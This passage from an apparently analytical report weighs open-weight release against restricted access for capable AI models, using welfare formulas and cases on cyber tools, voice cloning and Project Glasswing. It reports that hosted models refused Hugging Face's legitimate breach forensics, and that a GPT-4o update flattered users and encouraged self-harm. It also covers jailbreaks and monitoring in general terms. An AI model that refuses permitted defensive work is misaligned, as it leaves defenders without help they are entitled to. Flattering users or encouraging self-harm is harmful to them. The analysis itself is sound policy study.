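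Adding up the effect over all dates avoids this problem. The total is q/λ, the usefulness of the model multiplied by the average wait. In the third case, the total is 2.5 for attackers and 2 for defenders. The earlier calculation, in which honest users and attackers waited different lengths of time, was the same except that the waits were fixed instead of random.

Including opportunistic attackers can turn a net benefit into a net loss. If they have almost no chance of finding a substitute, λ is close to zero and the release adds nearly the full value of q at any date. In the first case, with q equal to 1 for them too, the release would add 0.607 for defenders, 0.135 for sophisticated attackers and about 1 for opportunistic ones. If a unit of capability does as much harm in any attacker's hands as it does good in a defender's, the release causes a net loss of 0.53. It becomes worthwhile only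 if opportunistic attackers do less than about 0.47 units of harm with each unit of capability. They may well do less, because many of them are unskilled, but there may also be very many of them.

### When fast substitution favours release

Commey finds that when sophisticated attackers will soon have a substitute for a model, the developer should release it only under certain conditions.

Let H be the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do with the model if the developer released it today. Commey discounts future harm at a rate of ρ per year. If the developer restricts the model, attackers still do λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) of H once they have a substitute. Release therefore adds only ρ/(λ_S + ρ) of H, and this fraction shrinks as λ_S rises.

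Let K be the net value of everything else that changes with the release. It includes the gains to defenders and other honest users, minus opportunistic misuse and any lasting loss from being unable to recall the weights. Release is better than restriction if

K > H × ρ/(λ_S + ρ).

If K is positive but smaller than H, the threshold is λ_S = ρ(H − K)/K. Suppose H is 100, K is 40 and ρ is 0.35, the discount rate Commey uses. The threshold is then 0.525, or an average wait of 1.9 years. Release is better than restriction if sophisticated attackers would get a substitute sooner than that on average, and worse if they would take longer.

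No threshold exists if K is negative, as when opportunistic misuse outweighs all the benefits. Release then does net harm even if every sophisticated attacker already has a perfect substitute. There is also no threshold if K is larger than H, because the benefits justify release even if those attackers would never get the capability any other way. The claim that states and criminal groups will soon have the same capability can therefore settle the question only when the other effects of release are good on balance but don't outweigh all the harm those attackers could do.

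This calculation assumes that harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability. In a fuller comparison, Commey assumes that harm rises more than proportionally as attackers gain an advantage over defenders.

### Comparing four release policies

Commey compares four policies: controlled access (hosted or limited to approved users), early access for defenders followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

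In the baseline calculation, sophisticated attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 17. Safeguards on open weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, but sophisticated attackers remove them, and the safeguards make the model 13% less useful to defenders. The table shows each policy's welfare score in this baseline and how often the policy came first when Commey repeated the calculation with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Only the differences between the welfare scores matter.

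| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The first two policies perform almost equally well in the baseline. The best window lasted 1.72 years, but Commey allowed no window longer than two years and warns against reading this length as a recommendation. Such a window gives defenders a head start only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute. Nearly a fifth of the window's wins across the 2,048 combinations were practically ties.

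Minimally restricted weights do much worse in the baseline than weights with safeguards, mainly because of opportunistic misuse. Safeguards that a determined attacker can remove are still valuable if they deter enough people who would not bother to remove them.

The inputs are illustrative, and the shares are not probabilities. Commey chose a range for each input and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges, but nobody knows whether real situations are spread evenly too. The shares also depend on the ranges chosen. With the same policies, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and 32.3% when they were wider, almost equal to the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards.

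Some of the support for release also comes from the assumptions. Commey assumes that, in most combinations, open weights bring greater general benefits, such as privacy and competition, than a defender-first window, which brings more than controlled access. Commey varied the size of these advantages but not their order. Controlled access came out best 31.5% of the time when the advantages were in the lowest quarter of their range and 6.5% of the time when they were in the highest quarter.

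The effect of each input is more informative than the overall shares. The share for controlled access fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' substitution to 12.9% in the fastest. It rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. These figures also depend on the ranges, but they suggest that people debating release may focus too much on what states can build and too little on how many amateurs would misuse an open model.

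Commey also tested what happens if people need time to put a published model to use. When this delay was added to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards was better than a defender-first window only if defenders used the model effectively sooner than sophisticated attackers did. That may be rare in software security, because patches take time to write and install.

### Who gets a substitute first

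No one has measured λ_S or λ_D for a real model. AISI and others have estimated how long it takes until anyone can download an equivalent, not how long a particular group needs to obtain and use one.

Attackers may often get access to a restricted model sooner than defenders, because they can steal weights or use other people's accounts, while a hospital has to obey the law and get its purchases approved. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers in the autumn of 2026 combined automated hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Law-abiding defenders could use the open models but not the resellers.

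Most attackers nevertheless depend on models that other people build. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the resources to develop their own AI models for attacks before 2027. The rest would use existing models. If attackers and small defenders are waiting for the same open model, they will get it on the same day. Commey's calculation cannot represent this case because it assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. Where both groups get substitutes mainly from open releases, a restriction delays them by about the same amount, and the result depends mostly on which side can make better use of the model.

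Opportunistic attackers also sometimes find substitutes. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that attacks increased at the same time as free automated tools for testing network security appeared. The attackers used such tools to look for systems connected to the internet and try lists of weak passwords, and the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of flaw. Withholding a model that discovers unknown flaws would have done little to stop these attacks, though it could still keep the same people from carrying out more difficult ones.

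Restrictions can delay even defenders who are paying customers. In July 2026, AI agents from an internal OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, which ran a large website for sharing models. Commey describes how Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

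In this case, the safeguards hindered a legitimate defender during an emergency, but a substitute was already available, so the delay was probably short. A smaller organisation might have waited much longer. Moonshot, for example, recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, and few hospitals have anywhere near that many. Commey points out that nobody has recorded how often hosted models refuse such requests or how long it takes a defender to get an exception.

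### Voice cloning

The argument that restriction mostly hurts defenders holds only if defenders have a good use for the model. Voice cloning is a useful test case. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, traces the term to research that provided artificial voices for people with motor neurone disease, who can lose the ability to speak. This use of voice cloning helps patients, but it does not protect anyone from fraud.

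*AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise* (Duffy, 2026) describes a California mother who lost thousands of dollars to scammers after a call that sounded like her daughter in distress. She rang her daughter only after paying, and found her safe at work. *SENTRY* (2026) cites a study in which AI voices persuaded people to comply more than 36% of the time in emotional situations.

The total damage is hard to estimate. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that complaints mentioning AI accounted for $893 million of Americans' fraud losses in 2025. Only a little over $5 million of this was lost to distress calls with cloned voices. The FBI thinks its figures may be too low, which is plausible because some victims never find out that a voice was fake.

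Listening carefully is not a reliable defence. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* tested volunteers on pairs of recordings. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the typical volunteer thought they came from one speaker 83.3% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11.1%. A larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), asked 1,768 people to judge speech from 138 systems. They recognised only 61.3% to 65.9% of the fakes from commercial systems and from those that work like language models. They improved with practice, but people have little time to practise during a frightening call.

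The best defences do not require any use of voice-cloning software. Duffy recommends contacting the relative in another way, and says that families can agree on a code word.

People who build automatic detectors may have more use for it. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 47.63% and 62.89% on recent recordings, where guessing would score about 50%. It attributes these scores to the detectors having learned from older systems. The report comes from a company that sells a competing product, but King also finds that detectors struggle with fakes from unfamiliar systems. Better detection therefore requires examples from new models. A developer can publish recordings made by a new model while keeping the model private, as OpenAI did with text generated by GPT-2.

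A better detector would still be hard to use on ordinary calls. King notes that every detector labels some real speech as fake. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every fake it caught, and most people would soon ignore it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that checking calls automatically could require widespread surveillance.

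Suppose, in Commey's formula, that sophisticated attackers again find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but that the model is worth 1 unit to an attacker and only 0.05 to a defender. After a year, release adds 0.135 for sophisticated attackers and 0.03 for defenders. It would add about 1 for opportunistic attackers if they had no substitute. Defenders' slower access no longer favours release, because they lose so little by waiting. The case for release then depends on other benefits, such as giving patients a voice, and a hosted service might provide many of those.

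This argument would have been strong for restricting the first good voice-cloning model, but it is weaker now that substitutes are easy to find. *LJ-Spoof* (2026) reports that open-source systems can clone a voice from five to ten seconds of speech. In April 2026, the developers of another system published its weights even though their *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) warned of impersonation and fraud. Restricting another model of the same quality would delay hardly anyone. A model that was much more convincing or easier to use could still add harm, as Flux probably did for sexual images.

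According to the project page for *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft published the text-to-speech model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code eleven days later, after finding that people had used it in ways the company had not intended. Users had already made a backup, and a year later anyone could still download a copy of the larger VibeVoice model, with instructions for cloning a voice. The removal may have stopped some casual users, but it could not stop anyone willing to search for a copy.

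Keeping the weights private does not guarantee a long delay either. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice service whose developers do not release the model's weights. The only safeguard against misuse of its instant clones is the user's statement that the speaker has agreed, so a scammer can get a clone by lying. The service's professional clones are harder to abuse because the speaker has to read a text live and the software checks that the voice matches.

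According to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the French AI company Mistral withheld only the component that turns a recording into a new voice from the public version of its speech model. Users can have text read aloud in the voices Mistral supplies, but they cannot clone anyone's voice. A scammer can still download a different model, but people who only want text read aloud lose almost nothing.

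## Limiting harmful uses without withholding the model

Mistral could publish most of its speech model because voice cloning was a separate part of it. A developer that can limit harmful uses separately doesn't have to accept or reject a model's benefits and harms together. In the earlier example, a model did 4 units of good and 10 of harm a month, and releasing it six months before a substitute arrived lost 36 units. Now suppose a safeguard prevents a share s of the harm but costs honest users a share c of the benefit. Releasing the model with the safeguard is worth

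[(1 − c)b − (1 − s)h]T.

If the safeguard stops 90% of the harm and 10% of the benefit, the release gains 15.6 units instead of losing 36. If it still stopped 10% of the benefit, the release would break even with only 64% of the harm stopped. A safeguard can therefore be far from perfect and still reverse the decision. A safeguard can also make a release less beneficial. For the mostly beneficial model (b = 10, h = 4), a crude filter that blocked half of the benefit and half of the harm would cut the gain from 36 units to 18.

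To limit harm without withholding a model, developers have controlled how people use a hosted version, removed a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, and given defenders a head start.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) uses "structured access" to mean letting people use a model without giving them what they would need to alter or copy it. He compares it to a key card that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, such as refusals, and others apply when people request access, as when a developer turns away anyone who wants a language model to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them.

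Claude Fable 5 passes risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, and Axios reports that it does the same with certain requests related to distillation. The weaker model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On one test of complete cyberattacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, while Mythos 5, which shares Fable's weights, succeeded 36.7% of the time. Redirecting a request therefore removes about half of the model's ability to help an attacker, unless Opus 4.8 also refuses.

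Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model rarely separates good uses from bad ones, because people either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. Microsoft, for example, published its chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who had it could generate every kind of reply, including the offensive ones. Mistral avoided this problem because reading text aloud and imitating a particular person's voice are different tasks.

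A developer that hosts its model can make finer distinctions between uses. OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged others, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It wanted to keep other companies from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3, but would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only questions about mathematics.

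A company that hosts its model can also correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall.

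Hosted safeguards sometimes fail too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that probably no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually. So it tried to ensure that jailbreaks were either narrow or took a lot of resources to develop, and relied on monitoring to catch people who succeeded. This should stop most opportunistic attackers. A sophisticated attacker may have the resources to develop a jailbreak but then has to use it without being noticed.

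Shevlane thinks technical methods could reduce the loss of privacy from monitoring, but for some work the loss remains serious. If hosted models had not refused to analyse the break-in at Hugging Face, the company would have had to send details of the attack to an outsider while its staff were still working out which passwords and keys the intruder had compromised. It kept those details private by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

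Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep a vetted model of their own in reserve for work that hosted models reject. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Commey suggests another option, an emergency mode in which the host would lift its safeguards for an identified investigator working on one case, keep tamper-evident records and review the work afterwards. Anthropic's October programme, which blocks fewer requests from approved security teams, could prevent many mistaken refusals, but a hospital that applies only once it is under attack may be approved too late.

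Critics also object that structured access gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and proposes a shared platform that would host models from many developers and control who may use each one. He also doubts that making a technology freely available spreads power evenly. Anyone can own handcuffs, but police officers gain most from them because the law lets them make arrests. Software for monitoring workers is more useful to an employer than to an employee. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they get no say in how others use it. This second argument is convincing for surveillance tools but weaker for a model that repairs software, since a small company that wants to fix its own programs needs only the freedom to use the model.

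The American order of June 2026 illustrates a risk of involving governments. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the concern was about a jailbreak, and said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government may have known more than it told the company.

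The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. The power to stop a model within hours is useful when the model is dangerous, but a government can also use it on a useful model by mistake. Had the models been open-weight, people who had already downloaded them could have kept using them.

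### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that publishes weights can't rely on monitoring or separate filters, so it has to make the model itself less dangerous. Models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and Casper and colleagues note that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, and users keep the privacy and freedom of open weights. Casper and colleagues warn that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so filtering can only make misuse harder.

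Experiments in 2025 had mixed results. O'Brien's team and another led by Chen greatly reduced what their models knew about biological threats. O'Brien's filter needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. In contrast, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the method. They can't easily compare the attempts, because developers often don't say how much text they removed. (O'Brien helped to write this review, so it is not an entirely independent judgement of his experiment.)

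Filtering training data does little to change simple tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. Its effects on knowledge seem to last better when it removes a whole field of science rather than a specialised topic, but removing a whole field also makes the model less useful to honest specialists. A model that knows too little virology to help an attacker can't help a vaccine researcher either. This loss may be acceptable for a general chatbot, because few users are virologists and those who are could use a hosted model instead.

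Filtering training data is also difficult in practice, because a filter has to recognise dangerous text in many languages and what is dangerous often depends on context. The developer may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Researchers also don't know whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from the harmless documents that remain.

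Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues considered it an open question whether filtering could limit it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, offers some evidence. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), filtering cut the model's score on the company's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Filtering therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

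The filtered version failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, which could matter to an attacker who gets only one attempt. But anyone who moved from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro still got a much better hacking tool. Making a model better at programming probably also makes it better at finding flaws in programs, and Moonshot presumably didn't want to give up the improvement in programming.

Moonshot's standard is that its weights should not extend what any model can do in cyberattacks. A release that meets this standard could still carry a large marginal risk. The best hosted models may be more capable, but their developers restrict the use of those abilities. An attacker who can't get past the restrictions could gain a lot from K3.1 Pro if it is much more capable than the best model already available for download.

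Filtering also limits defenders as much as attackers. Anthropic can give approved security teams a less restricted version of Fable, but nobody can switch K3.1 Pro's missing knowledge back on. Moonshot could combine the two methods by publishing the filtered weights and hosting the unfiltered version for approved teams.

A developer can also host a model for a while before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues favour this because it lets the developer look for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while it still can. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, but published the weights eleven days after hosted access began, which left very little time to discover how people would misuse the model.

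### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Developers can give defenders a model first, with its capabilities intact, in the hope that they will fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. It first wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, and to try them on a less capable model.

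Project Glasswing's launch partners also included Amazon's cloud business, Google, the chip maker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic offered them and the 40 or so other organisations up to $100 million in credits to use the model. It also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received.

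The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provided early independent evidence. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the simulated network had no active defenders, the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly protected systems once it had access to them.

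Anthropic widened access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model or its successors |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic begins admitting about 150 more organisations, subject to security checks |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5 with filters; existing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because of the American order; Anthropic's other models are unaffected |
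| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring general access |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

The organisations invited in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, the project's participants, about 200 in all, were well under 1% of those who needed access. However, a repair to a widely used program protects every user who installs it, so the project could help many organisations that never had the model.

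In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet developed the strong, precise safeguards it would need for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. The company may have accepted less precise safeguards, since it acknowledged on 12 June that many users found the safeguards too broad. The public got the model's other abilities nine weeks after the April announcement, but most security teams outside the project had to wait six months to apply for access to its full hacking abilities.

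Some observers distrusted the arrangement. Willison thought the danger could justify a huge investment of time and money, but regretted that only trusted partners could take part. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic asked the public to trust its results without publishing the details. Anthropic said it withheld them because describing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason to hide individual flaws for a while, but the secrecy also made the company's claims hard to check.

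Anthropic had commercial reasons for restricting the model. Its credits paid for use of its own product, which introduced large customers to a model they would later have to pay for. Commey points out that a company can profit from controlled access whether or not the restriction improves security. The project could still have succeeded despite a selfish motive. Its value depends on how much the partners repaired and whether attackers would otherwise have had a similar model.

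### What defenders repaired

Large companies seem to have used their head start well. After a month, Anthropic reported that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, had found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

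Public records show a similar increase. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations and found that June's total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Companies often publish a flaw along with its repair, so the increase probably reflects many repairs as well as discoveries. Some of it may have come from companies spending more on the search, and with that spending they might have found many of the same flaws using older models.

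Anthropic has published the most complete figures for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

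The share of flaws repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for repair almost tripled. Maintainers repaired 532 flaws in a little over five months. At that rate, they would need nearly four more years to repair the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

These figures cover flaws of every severity and include discoveries by other Claude models. The waiting list may be shorter than it looks, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without independent checks. But the dashboard counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the November update removed many duplicates, so the totals for the two dates are not strictly comparable.

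Checking the model's discoveries also takes time. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, including some that had already been reported and some that maintainers were unlikely to fix.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found further reasons for caution after about five months. Anthropic's dashboard then listed 421 repairs, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. In 18 cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, but he agrees that tools like Claude are very useful for finding them.

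Companies repaired their software much faster than open-source projects did, even with a weaker model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, they used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers who must handle outsiders' reports. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix. Still, giving more volunteers access to Mythos would not have helped much if they already had more reports than they could handle. Many needed people to write and check repairs, although a model can help with that too.

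### How soon rivals drew level

The first sign that a rival had caught up came on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks, and concludes that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models exceeded that trend.

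In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was generally available. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos withheld less capability from the public than it seemed to. It also disadvantaged excluded defenders less, since they could use GPT-5.5 for any work its safeguards allowed.

However, the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to 13), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The Decoder reports that the newer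 Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. It also reports that Mythos identified five problems in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Several AI tools had already searched curl's code, though, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, but that its main advantages in finding flaws may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

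There is therefore no single date when rivals drew level. GPT-5.5 matched the early version within a month, but by June it had not matched the partners' version on Epoch AI's index. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

OpenAI also restricts the use of its hosted models for hacking, so even after a rival caught up, an attacker might have to wait for an open model with the same abilities. By the autumn, an open model could turn published Firefox patches into working exploits, which made it more urgent for users to install the patches that Project Glasswing had produced.

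### Whether defenders can finish in time

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender-first window works. The window lasts τ years, after which everyone gets the model. It works if a selected defender finishes repairing its systems before the window closes and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. In the formula, the defender finishes at a random time, with a rate of μ per year, and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ_S.

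The chance density for finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from 0 to τ gives

μ/(μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

The first factor is the chance that the defender would win the race if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

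For an illustration, take μ = 2, so that repairs take six months on average, and λ_S = 2.18, which gives attackers an average wait of 5.5 months. This is the middle of the UK institute's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. With a one-year window, the chance that the defender finishes in time is

2/4.18 × (1 − e^(−4.18)) ≈ 0.47.

A longer window would hardly help, because even one that never closed would raise the chance only to 0.48. Shortening the one-year window to six months would lower the chance to 0.42. Faster repairs would make more difference. If they averaged three months instead of six, the chance with a one-year window would rise to about 0.65. In Commey's own example, where repairs take two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, the chance with a one-year window is only 0.11.

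The 0.47 figure is not a forecast for Project Glasswing, because the formula treats a measured lag as a constant rate. It assumes that attackers without a substitute are equally likely to find one in any month, including the first. If they had to wait exactly 5.5 months, the defender's chance would be 1 − e^(−2 × 5.5/12), or about 0.60. Others might also take longer than usual to match a sudden advance like Mythos, while a theft could end the wait immediately.

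The repair rate may be too optimistic for open-source software. Even if all 629 repairs known by November were to flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws had been repaired by then, more than five months after that date. With μ = 2, the figure should have been about 59%. A rate of about 1.1 fits the 39% and would lower the chance of success with a one-year window from 0.47 to about 0.32. Unannounced repairs and invalid reports could make the true rate higher, but users also need time to install the repairs. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, which suggests a much higher rate, but that average presumably leaves out unrepaired flaws.

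The formula describes one typical defender and assumes that its repairs work and that no selected organisation leaks the model. It also doesn't account for how many people the repairs protect. A window could succeed for a large browser company but fail for a small project whose code runs in thousands of hospitals.

Commey therefore recommends timing the wider release by defenders' progress, such as how many repairs they have tested and how much important open-source software they have covered, instead of setting a fixed date. Developers can also pay for repairs and help organisations install them. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repaired software to users.

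## When severe or irreversible harm justifies withholding

In the earlier formula, (b − h)T, misuse causes harm at a steady rate, so a short delay can prevent only a little of it. But some harms are so large that even a month of them would be terrible. A release might also do permanent damage that a few months of testing could have prevented.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some very capable models will be too risky to open "at least initially", because nobody can recall published weights. These models may become safe to publish later, once safeguards improve and society is better prepared. Economists have a theory of when the benefits of such a delay outweigh its drawbacks.

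### The value of keeping a choice open

The theory was first developed for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the consequences are uncertain. Development can't be undone, so only preservation leaves the choice open. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks, because the average leaves out the value of being able to learn more and then choose differently. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD notes that it arises only if the future is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is an opportunity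 to learn.

The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose releasing it would bring a benefit of b₁ in the first period and b₂ in the second. There is a probability q that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes irreversible harm H. Releasing it now has an expected value of

b₁ + b₂ − qH.

If the developer waits one period, it finds out whether the model is dangerous and releases it only if it is not. It loses b₁ but gets b₂ with a probability of 1 − q, so waiting is worth (1 − q)b₂. Waiting is better if

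H > b₂ + b₁/q.

With b₁ = b₂ = 10 and q = 0.05, the developer should wait if H is above 210. But the expected value of releasing, 20 − 0.05H, is positive for any H below 400, so a developer that asks only whether the release would do more good than harm will wrongly release when H is between 210 and 400. If H is 300, for example, releasing the model is worth 5 units on average, but waiting is worth 9.5.

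In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) treat option value as a kind of tax on acting now. At H = 300, a developer that expected to learn nothing would gain nothing by waiting, because a later release would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 and it would choose not to release the model. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9.5. This tax of 9.5 exceeds the 5 units that an immediate release is worth, so waiting is better. At H = 100, the tax is 4.5 and immediate release is still better, at 15 units compared with 9.5 for waiting. Option value always weakens the case for an irreversible action, but the action may still be worth taking.

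Other developers can also make the model available. Suppose that if it is dangerous, others will release a harmful equivalent in the second period with probability s, bringing both the benefit and the harm. Waiting is then worth (1 − q)b₂ + qs(b₂ − H), and it is better than release if

H > b₂ + b₁/[q(1 − s)].

With s = 0.8, the threshold rises from 210 to 1,010. Waiting prevents the harm in only one dangerous case out of five, so the harm has to be about five times as large to justify the same sacrifice. A large enough harm still justifies waiting even if others are very likely to release an equivalent. If they are certain to, there is no threshold, because waiting would achieve nothing.

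The example makes waiting look simpler than it is. It assumes that a safe model is just as useful after the delay, that nobody steals the weights in the meantime, and that rivals release nothing in the first period. It also treats s as fixed, although one developer's choice may influence others. Above all, it assumes the developer will know for certain by the end of the first period whether the model is dangerous.

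### What a developer can learn by waiting

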